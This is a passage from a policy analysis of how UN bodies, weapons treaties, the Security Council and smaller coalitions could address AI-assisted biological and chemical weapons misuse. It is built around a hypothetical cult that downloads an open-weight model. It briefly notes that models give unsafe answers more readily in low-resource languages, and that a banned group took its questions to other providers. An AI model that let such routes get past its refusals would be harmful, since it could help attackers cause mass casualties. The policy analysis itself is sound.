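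India's list shows how the same thing could happen with technology. Terrorists may use encrypted messages and trekking apps, but journalists and hikers use them too. If officials treat using these tools as suspicious, they will watch many people who have nothing to do with terrorism.

Searching everyone's chatbot conversations for signs of a weapons plot would have this problem on a very large scale. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system checks 100 million users and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people. Many would be students, doctors and novelists. In some countries, the police might treat the alert as evidence.

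Defenders reply that the current texts already protect rights. In paragraph 9 of the Strategy review, the Assembly insists that counter-terrorism measures must comply with international law, including human rights law, and in paragraph 8 it warns that abuses can fuel terrorism. The Algeria principles contain similar language, and UNOCT set up a section for human rights and gender in January 2022. These safeguards matter, but Saul points out that no mechanism reviews how governments carry out the Strategy. Just Security adds that human-rights impact assessments are still not standard practice in the UN's own counter-terrorism work.

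India replies differently, arguing that the right to life is the first human right and that terrorism attacks it most directly. Governments do have a duty to protect people from being killed, and that duty can justify some intrusion. But a government still has to show that a particular measure would help prevent attacks and that a less intrusive one would not work as well.

The most convincing answer is to make the request more specific. Many measures against AI-assisted biological weapons don't require watching the public or deciding who is a terrorist. For example, DNA suppliers can check orders, governments can control certain equipment, and developers can test models before release. Some monitoring would remain, because AI companies look for dangerous requests from their own users. Governments would need rules on when a company may give a customer's name to the police.

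A paragraph along these lines would name the weapons, list the measures and require a court's approval before officials could read anyone's conversations. It would still be difficult to negotiate, because the European Union and many others would want strong language on human rights, which the United States tried to cut in 2026. The sponsors might do better to write protections into the measures themselves, such as the requirement for a court's approval, than to add another general paragraph on rights for the United States to oppose.

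## Raising misuse in the UN's AI-specific processes

A delegate who finds the counter-terrorism texts too hard to change can turn to the UN bodies and meetings that deal specifically with AI. More AI specialists take part in these than in the weapons bodies, and the heads of leading AI companies have spoken at one of them. But the scientific panel at the centre of this work has so far written only a few sentences about biological and chemical misuse, and apparently none about nuclear weapons or terrorism.

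### From the Global Digital Compact to the panel

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding annex to the Pact for the Future, in September 2024. They promised "to identify and mitigate risks" from new technology and to ensure human oversight of it. This promise is broad enough to cover weapons but does not mention them specifically. The Compact matters here mainly because governments also agreed in it to create the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts.

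The General Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI that year. The United States led the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and China was among its 123 co-sponsors. It covers only non-military AI. China then led the second, on equal opportunities to use the technology. Both are non-binding and passed by consensus, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*.

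In August 2025 the Assembly set up the panel and the Dialogue through resolution 79/325, again without a vote. The resolution's stated aims were sustainable development and closing digital divides, not security, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Agreement broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member.

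The members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, are the co-chairs.

### What the panel wrote about weapons

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Misuse of biology or chemistry comes up in four places:

- The executive summary contains a warning that "novice private actors" may use AI maliciously in fields such as fraud, cybersecurity and biotechnology.
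- A box on cyberattacks mentions possible help for private actors "in the proliferation of biological or other threats".
- A list of evidence gaps includes "malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-State actors".
- A passage on the panel's mandate excludes such misuse where it concerns the military domain.

The panel's fullest statement on this is in its list of gaps. It writes that AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood. The entry's heading mentions chemical technologies, but its text covers only biology.

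The panel's doubts fit the evidence better than its claim about expertise, given the result of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and the lack of any published trial on deployment. The panel refers to "studies" here without naming any. For the line about proliferation, it cites a 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. That update predates the laboratory trial.

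The panel makes no recommendation about weapons. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it would normally leave recommendations to governments. It plans shorter thematic briefs on subjects that include the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not weapons, although it has left the list open. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

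Guterres said at the launch that "the science is here" and that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026), but the panel had just told governments that it could not yet draw confident conclusions about chemical and biological misuse.

Some of the panel's general findings are more relevant to weapons. It judges that developers of open-weight models have almost no ability to limit misuse, and that even companies with closed models cannot yet limit it enough. Government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. Models also give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Someone asking about a toxin in such a language might therefore get an answer that the model would refuse to give in English, though the answer might also be worse.

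### The limit to non-military AI

Resolution 79/325 restricts both the panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain" and bars them from dealing with AI "for military purposes". This keeps them out of the First Committee's disputes about armed forces and probably made it easier for governments to create them. The restriction does not mention crime or terrorism, so whether they can discuss an attacker's use of AI depends on what counts as a military purpose.

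On an ordinary reading, a cult or a lone attacker is committing a crime and has no military purpose. The panel seems to agree, since it counts misuse by non-state actors among the gaps in its evidence. It excludes chemical and biological misuse only "to the extent that" this concerns the military domain. Other cases are harder to place:

| Case | Within the mandate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lone attacker asks a chatbot how to make a toxin | Yes | A civilian is using a civilian product to commit a crime |
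| A cult downloads a biological model that a company published for vaccine research | Yes | Neither the company nor the cult is a military body |
| An armed group uses a chatbot to write rocket software | Unclear | The group is not a state's army, but it is preparing to fight |
| A university scientist does research that could support a state's weapons programme | Unclear | The declared purpose is civilian, and outsiders may be unable to check it |
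| An army laboratory uses AI to design a nerve agent | No | Both the user and the purpose are military |

The limit therefore excludes a government that is building weapons for its army, which is the case the biological and chemical treaties mainly address. It would also complicate any study of professional scientists, the best-documented users of AI in this field. Anthropic, for example, described a grant application for civilian research at a military institute. The panel would have to decide whether to classify such work by its stated aim or by the institute doing it. A government that disliked the inquiry could object that the work was military and so outside the panel's remit, but that would raise questions about what its army was doing with dangerous viruses.

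The resolution does not restrict the Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security and can discuss terrorists and armies in the same meeting.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss how countries can cooperate so that AI supports development and narrows digital divides. The organisers chose four themes, including the social and technical effects of AI, access for poorer countries, and safety, which was the natural place to raise weapons.

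The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs. Governments did not negotiate it, so it does not commit them to anything. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, lists the recurring themes in its notice *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* as AI divides, infrastructure and skills, human rights, children and international cooperation. The notice does not mention weapons or terrorism. A delegate may have raised them in a speech, but they did not become a main subject.

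The size of the meeting may be part of the reason. CADE counts more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 participants and 170 countries. Even 163 delegations speaking for three minutes each would take more than eight hours, so the two-day meeting had little time for a specialised subject.

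The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Before the first, the co-chairs invited governments and other participants to volunteer to lead the thematic discussions (Digital Watch, *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*). If the co-chairs do so again, a government that led the safety discussion could add misuse to that discussion's agenda without having to negotiate a text.

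### The Security Council hears from the companies

The Security Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023. The Chinese delegate wanted to keep AI from turning into a "runaway horse", while the American delegate objected to its use for censorship or repression. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired another meeting in 2024.

On 23 September 2026 France brought three company heads to the Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose website hosts open-weight models. Bengio, co-chair of the scientific panel, also spoke, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

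#### Amodei's proposed ban

Amodei named misuse and loss of control as the two main global risks from AI. He suggested that governments start with "narrow" agreements every UN member could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). This is the most specific proposal about weapons of mass destruction reported from the UN's AI processes.

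A ban in those words would mostly repeat the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and resolution 1540. The term "AI bioweapons", which Stanciuc (2026) uses in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, could even cast doubt on whether those texts already cover such weapons.

A new agreement might still help, because it could include the few states outside the BWC and hardly any government could openly oppose it. It would fill a gap if it also required developers to test their models before release. Amodei's other suggestions come closer to this. He asked for common standards for testing models, better evaluation methods, and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Anthropic already tests its models for dangerous biology, so a common standard might cost it less than it would cost smaller rivals.

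The Council could impose such a standard on every state, as it did with the duties in resolution 1540, unless a permanent member vetoed it.

#### The other speakers

Delangue told the Council that the biggest risk was "asymmetry" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He presented open-source models as an important remedy. He has a commercial interest in such models, but concentration of power is a legitimate concern. Even if open-source models reduce it, developers can still do very little about misuse of a model once people have downloaded it, as the panel pointed out.

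*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for governments to license the most advanced AI. A licence could require a developer to show, before release, that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons. Governments would still have to agree on who issues the licences and what counts as dangerous help.

Altman said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. The news reports do not mention any proposal from him about weapons or any decision by the Council. In November, Frederick Humphries of Microsoft told the Council how quickly attackers now exploit weaknesses in software.

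### What governments want from the UN

The United States objects to control of AI by international bodies. In September Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that nobody can effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), a Hungarian report. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices.

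Kratsios has a point about timing, because a rule based on tests of 2025 models could already be out of date. But governments regulate new medicines before anyone fully understands them, by requiring companies to test them first. The scientific panel also warns that it may be too late to act by the time firm evidence exists.

The United States voted against appointing the panel, even though the panel has no power to regulate anyone. This suggests that a sponsor would not win American support more easily by proposing an exchange of information instead of regulation. The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace called the panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate. She said that her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

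China argues for limits through the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council for stronger regulation, emergency arrangements and cross-border cooperation. He also accused some major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to the Russian technology site CNews. China also has an interest in this position, because a rule against monopoly would affect the United States most. According to the panel's report, 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China.

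China might not support strict controls on dangerous models. The complaints it has made in the 1540 Committee about export controls could apply equally to a rule that withheld biological software. The dispute also extends beyond the United States and China. France and Britain also called for stronger action at the September meeting, and Britain plans to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027.

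Many developing countries care most about access. In *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked the Geneva Dialogue for financing and measurable progress. These countries also have little say in the rules. The panel's report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

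As in the BWC talks, a sponsor of a text on misuse could offer something practical in return for support. Most governments lack the computers and specialists to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers in their own languages. Help with these tests would improve security and give those countries skills they could use for other purposes.

### The Second Committee vote

In November 2026 Russia submitted a resolution to the General Assembly's Second Committee supporting the panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. The text opposes monopolies in AI, calls for wider access and excludes military uses, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The published accounts mention no passage about terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

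The Committee approved the AI governance draft by 79 votes to 57, on 24 November according to Russia's UN mission. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release of 25 November, gives 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant gives 42. The EconoTimes figure may be a slip, because it gives the same number for a trade resolution from the same meeting. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

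The Assembly created two bodies without a vote, but fifteen months later only about 41 per cent of UN members voted for a text supporting them. Few of the opponents objected to the bodies themselves. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The European Union said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before its real discussions had begun. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.

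Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed the Western objections as pretexts for delay.

Governments that want the same body can evidently still disagree over who sponsors a text and when. A paragraph on AI-assisted terrorism would probably have swayed few of the 57 states that opposed the Russian draft, and the vote would have made the paragraph look more controversial than it is.

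### Experts and access to developers

The panel has an advantage over most of the weapons bodies because it already exists and must report every year. It finished its preliminary report about three months after its first meeting. The AI report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) took 20 months, and the BWC still has no scientific body. The panel's speed may partly explain why it wrote so little about weapons.

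The panel's members are specialists in AI and its effects on society, and the list of disciplines in its mandate does not include biosecurity or arms control. The rapporteurs who helped with the report came from UN bodies for industry, telecommunications, human rights, peace operations and culture, and none came from the UN's disarmament or counter-terrorism offices. The panel's task is to analyse existing research, so it cannot run laboratory trials or make companies hand over their test results.

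The AI processes' contact with developers is a limited advantage, because the OPCW and the BWC's members have also had contact with leading developers. FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) records that technology companies attended the Geneva Dialogue; chief executives have also addressed the Council. The AI processes attract more senior people, which is useful for publicity, but a company's biosecurity staff would probably know more about how a model failed a particular test.

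The panel considers the existing meetings between governments, scientists and leading developers too partial and irregular. It suggests the UN as one possible host for a permanent forum. There, weapons experts could ask several companies the same questions and compare the answers, which is difficult at a lunchtime briefing.

Governments could ask the panel now for a brief on chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors, since it has said it is ready to take on tasks from member states. The UN's disarmament office and the OPCW could lend it specialists. Governments should ask at which stage of a weapons effort AI helps, whom it helps and which models the evidence covers. The panel would then have to decide how much of its answer to publish, because attackers could use a precise account of where AI helps most.

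## Choosing among the channels

A brief from the scientific panel would give governments better evidence but would not oblige them to act on it. The weapons treaty bodies and the Security Council's committees work with duties that already bind governments, but most have few AI specialists, and several can agree on new text only if nobody objects. The choice therefore depends on whether someone with a concern about AI misuse mainly needs evidence or a legal duty, and on how long they can wait.

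| Channel | Legal force | Who is bound | Decision rule | Scientific staff | Contact with AI developers | Time from proposal to decision | Strongest text so far on AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee | None; it recommends | Nobody, though the Secretariat carries out requests | Majority vote | None; UNODA and UNIDIR help | Little on record | Under three months, once a year | Mentions of non-state actors in texts on military AI |
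| BWC | Binding treaty; most meeting texts are not binding | 189 member states | Consensus | None; a support unit of four | Briefings beside meetings | Years | Draft passages on "emerging and converging technologies" |
| OPCW | Binding treaty; expert advice is not binding | More than 190 member states | Consensus preferred, voting possible | Advisory board of 25, inspectors, laboratories | Expert meetings and outreach | 20 months for a report on AI | That report, with 16 recommendations |
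| IAEA | Binding safeguards; security guidance is advice | States with safeguards agreements | Consensus preferred, voting possible | Inspectors and analysts | Little on record | Probably years for new guidance | A 2022 publication, mainly on AI's benefits |
| 1540 Committee | Binding resolution; the Committee's guides are advice | All UN members | Consensus of fifteen | Nine expert posts, not all filled | None on record | Unknown; no AI proposal has got that far | Resolution 2663, on science and technology in general |
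| CTC | Binding resolution 1373; guiding principles are advice | All UN members | Consensus of fifteen | CTED's terrorism specialists | Regular, mostly with online platforms | 14 months for drones, 26 for finance | Delhi Declaration, on new technologies in general |
| AI-specific processes | None | Nobody | Co-chairs' summaries; votes in the Assembly | Panel of 40 | The closest of the seven | About four months for the panel's first report | An entry in the panel's list of evidence gaps |

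The times are only a rough guide, because each is based on the body's most recent action resembling a proposal on AI. For the First Committee, that was the draft text on AI in nuclear command, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies dates to 16 October 2025. The full Assembly had voted on it by the end of the year.

The decision rule probably matters more than anything else in the table. In October 2026, 163 states at the General Assembly voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons and five voted against, including the United States and Russia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). A month later, members of a treaty on conventional weapons discussed the same subject in Geneva, but they needed consensus to act. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia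 objected. The conference agreed only to spend two more years on proposals, which may be voluntary, as Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports.

A government with many supporters and a few powerful opponents will therefore get further in the Assembly. But outvoting those opponents gains it very little if it needs something from them, such as control over companies on their territory.

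### Where the open-weight case could go

In the case of the open-weight model, government testers found the danger in November, after a cult abroad had downloaded it. If that were November 2026, the testers' government would have these options in early December:

| Channel | Who could raise it | Next opportunity | What it could decide | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee | Any UN member | October 2027 | To request a report on open-weight biological models | No state alone |
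| BWC | Any member state | Annual meeting, 14–16 December 2026; review conference, 2027 | In 2027, a shared reading of Article IV or a study by the new science mechanism | Any member state |
| OPCW | Any member state or the Director-General | Executive Council, normally in March | To study the model, if it also helps with toxins | No state alone |
| IAEA | Any member state | Board of Governors, normally in March | Nothing useful about a virus | No state alone |
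| 1540 Committee | Any Security Council member | New programme of work, due in early 2027 | To write a voluntary guide or add a question to the matrix | Any of the fifteen members |
| CTC | Any Security Council member | Any meeting the members arrange | To ask CTED for a report or add to the guiding principles | Any of the fifteen members |
| AI-specific processes | Governments; experts and companies can speak at the Dialogue | Global Dialogue, May 2027 | The panel could write a brief; the Dialogue can only discuss | No state alone, though one could dispute the mandate |

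None of these meetings would do much about the cult. The testers' government should directly warn the government of the country where the cult operates, through the police or intelligence services. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, from a dialogue run by a non-profit and an American think tank, proposes that each government name one official technical contact for safety problems involving AI and biology. A warning could then go straight to someone who would understand it.

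Naming the model publicly would also be dangerous. The UN streams the BWC's public meetings live, so a delegate who named it there would tell other attackers which model to download. Describing the problem in general terms and giving the name in private would be safer. The two Security Council committees have an advantage here because they do most of their work in private.

The UN bodies could do more about the next such model. The BWC's annual meeting would be a better time to introduce a new subject than the Working Group's session the week before, on 7–11 December, because delegations have only those five days left to settle their disputes over sanctions, money and consensus. At the annual meeting, a member could use the case to show why the treaty needs scientific advice, without asking for a decision.

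At the 2027 review conference, members could go further and agree that the "necessary measures" in Article IV include checking certain biological models before publication. This would be the most useful legal result from any of the seven channels, because it would clarify a duty that already binds 189 states. It would also be among the hardest to get, because governments that want access to such models might object, as might the United States if it saw the wording as international regulation of AI.

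The OPCW could move sooner if the model also designed toxins, since its Director-General can ask his scientific advisers for advice without member states' agreement. In the First Committee, no single state could block a request for a report, but the sponsor would have to wait ten months to make the request.

A researcher or company without a government's support could do little more than speak at the Global Dialogue or help organise a side event at a BWC meeting.

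### The case for the weapons bodies

People who would start with the weapons bodies point out that much of the work is already done. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) must cover the full range of threats, which now includes AI-enabled risks. *Biological Weapons*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, argues for strengthening the treaty now, partly because AI could help attackers develop more potent or more targeted agents. Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, treat the BWC as one of two immediate priorities and call for more staff, better monitoring and penalties for members that break the rules.

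The best argument for using the weapons bodies is the existing ban. Their members already agree that nobody may make a biological weapon, so a discussion of AI can go straight to how governments should prevent it, whereas delegates in an AI forum might first spend years defining a dangerous capability. The diplomats and scientists who work on the weapons treaties also have long experience with research that could lead to either a vaccine or a weapon.

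The record supports this argument only in part. The OPCW produced by far the most detailed study of AI misuse in its field, while neither BWC members as a group nor the 1540 Committee appears to have adopted a text that mentions AI. All three have a mandate on weapons, but the OPCW also has standing scientific advisers and a Director-General who can start a study himself. These institutional features may explain the difference more than the subject does.

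The most serious objection to using weapons treaties is that they bind states, not the companies that hold the new capability. The chemical industry was mostly private too, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention works because governments pass laws that bind companies and let inspectors into their plants. A weapons treaty can therefore reach an AI developer, but only through the government of the country where the developer operates. This is harder with software than with chemical plants because users can copy a model to another country in minutes.

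Speakers on a UNIDIR panel suggested ways to bring developers closer to the BWC. Geoffrey Otim proposed a common safety framework for AI that designs biological material, with shared filters, access levels based on risk, guidelines on developers' responsibilities, and expectations for audits. According to UNIDIR, Cassidy Nelson wanted members to extend voluntary codes of conduct to AI engineers, many of whom have no biosecurity training. These ideas could influence a careful company but would not stop a careless one unless its government made the rules compulsory.

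Borkar and colleagues want to amend the BWC to widen its definition of a biological weapon, which they think focuses too much on diseases of people, animals and plants. But the virus in the open-weight case is already illegal, and an amendment would bind only the members that accepted it.

### The case for the AI processes

Hardly anyone argues outright that the AI processes should replace the weapons bodies, but speakers at the Security Council's September meeting proposed measures that would apply mainly to developers. Amodei and Altman both asked for common standards for testing models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman also wanted rapid reporting of AI incidents and secure channels for sharing information about threats, and that Bengio called for a common definition of an AI incident.

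The case for this approach is that a developer can act before anyone else. It can test a model before release, refuse a request and notice a suspicious customer. Anthropic found the scientists described in its September report by examining its own users' activity, and no UN weapons body could have seen their requests.

Another reason to work through AI forums is that the same general-purpose model may help with a toxin, a computer attack and the purchase of controlled goods. A single testing standard could cover all three, and it would be wasteful for separate bodies to negotiate separate tests with the model's developer.

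A rule on testing before release is also the only measure discussed here that might have prevented the open-weight case altogether.

But the AI forums don't bind companies either, and a critic quoted by Newsday in 2025 predicted that the forums would be "mostly powerless". The same article reports that experts, including senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for a binding agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, citing the bans on nuclear tests and biological weapons as precedents. With less than a month to go, governments do not appear close to one.

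The United States and China, whose companies matter most, want different things. FinanzNachrichten's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that the United States opposes international control of AI, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries at the September meeting to promote open-source ecosystems. He also said that technology companies should accept regulation by law. China might therefore support testing but resist a rule against open-weight biological models.

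### The case for linking them

A third group would divide the work between the weapons bodies and those who develop or oversee AI. The INHR/CNAS recommendations are the fullest version of this idea. They come from a dialogue among experts from 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, and 15 organizations have endorsed them, among them research centres in Tianjin and Baltimore. (The 20 recommendations do not necessarily reflect the view of every participant.)

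INHR/CNAS want governments to consider creating a process to give BWC members scientific advice on AI. They also want developers to test models before release, and governments to build their own testing teams, which would use safe substitutes in the laboratory if a real experiment could create something dangerous. INHR/CNAS also recommend that governments require checks on DNA orders and on the makers of desktop machines that produce DNA, and that they consider limits on releasing models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.

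In the open-weight case, each part of this plan would apply at a different time. Testing might catch the model in March, the list of national contacts would speed up the warning in November, and DNA checks might stop the cult even if the first two failed. Advice to BWC members would come much later, but might lead to a clearer duty on governments. The plan's main attraction is that it does not depend on any one forum working well.

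Informal links have been easy to arrange. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that UNIDIR and the BWC's support unit ran an online briefing on frontier AI in February 2026. American and Chinese developers briefed BWC members that August. UNIDIR has also held dialogues between researchers and people working on the treaty. According to UNIDIR, RAND used one of these to present a scale that grades AI biological tools by risk, so that governments can spot the most dangerous early without restricting the rest. The weapons bodies and the AI panel could use the scale as a shared way to discuss a particular model.

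Formal links have no comparable record and could do harm. The United States voted against the AI panel's appointment but co-hosted an event on AI tools at the BWC. If the BWC's science mechanism had to write joint reports with the panel, American opposition to the panel might spread to the mechanism. A joint report would also need approval under two sets of rules, so it could not appear until the slower approval was complete.

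Sharing people and evidence would be safer than sharing decisions. The OPCW could lend a chemist to the panel, for example, and if BWC members create the mechanism, the panel could lend an AI specialist to a temporary working group under the convention. Each body would still publish its own findings. Sana Zakaria, another speaker in UNIDIR's panel discussion, suggested that the mechanism's findings on AI should reach members quickly enough to guide practical help under Article X. That might win support from governments that care more about assistance than about AI.

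Linking also has a weakness, because shared evidence does not oblige governments to act. A government that already knew about the dangerous model could still do nothing.

### If the present forums stay blocked

Failure in the BWC talks would strengthen the argument for using another channel. CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The General Assembly based the Secretary-General's investigation mechanism partly on that treaty in 1987, and the Assembly can decide by vote. A majority could therefore ask the Secretary-General to bring AI specialists into the mechanism or update its technical guidelines, even if Russia or Iran objected.

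But because the Protocol covers only use in war, it would not apply to the cult. It also has no regular meetings of members and no secretariat, so it could support better investigations but could not replace the BWC.

A Security Council resolution requiring every state to have laws on testing dangerous models would be more powerful. The Council can act quickly when its members agree. In 2014 it adopted a binding resolution on people travelling to fight abroad about three months after the Islamic State group captured major Iraqi cities, according to Just Security.

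According to Stanciuc, Amodei told the Council that AI misuse was serious enough to concern the Council itself, not only economic and technology ministries. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* reports that the Council had also held an informal dialogue on AI three weeks earlier.

Such a resolution could leave each government to write its own law, as resolution 1540 does. That might suit Russia, whose deputy ambassador told the Council in September that states should decide on controls at the national level, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. The United States, which has a veto, would be harder to persuade.

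#### Smaller groups of governments

*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, makes the main published argument for negotiating outside the UN. Lewis thinks an agreement on AI and biological weapons needs a small number of participants who share a sense of danger and a wish to act on it. He considers the UN's membership too broad for that and thinks any agreement without China would have limited value. He suggests that governments ask what they need to add to existing treaties such as the BWC.

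Lewis has a good point about numbers, as the 189 BWC members have shown by arguing over single words. But a few governments could not bind the rest, and the cult might live in a country outside the group. He also wrote in August that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. Within weeks, Washington and Beijing were discussing a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. Axios reported after the September summit that the United States had announced such a channel.

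It could carry a warning about a dangerous model within a day if both governments were willing to use it that way. But it was designed for two rival governments, so someone would still have to warn the country where the cult was working.

Patrick and Barton suggest that like-minded governments cooperate more closely to hold violators of the BWC to account. Such a group could also agree on common checks for DNA orders, starting with the countries where the largest suppliers are based. These checks would do more to hinder the cult than a general declaration on AI, because the cult would probably need to buy DNA. A supplier in a country outside the group could undermine the checks, much as Just Security warns that one country's weak rules on new payment methods can undermine everyone else's.

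#### Arrangements with companies

Lewis opposes letting business leaders negotiate as equals with states, since he fears that talks would turn into seminars. His objection is reasonable for a treaty but less convincing for exchanging warnings, because companies hold most of the information.

Technology firms already cooperate in this way against terrorism. Just Security cites the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism as an example of companies writing and enforcing their own standards, and considers such arrangements an imperfect but useful check until governments agree on something more complete. AI developers could set up a similar exchange about customers they have banned for dangerous biological work. One group that Anthropic banned took its sensitive questions to other companies' models, and a shared warning might have made that harder.

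The companies would need rules to protect innocent scientists, including a way to appeal, because one mistaken ban could otherwise cut a researcher off from every major model. Governments would also have to decide when a company must tell the police. The exchange would not cover people who run an open-weight model privately, because they may never have an account to ban.
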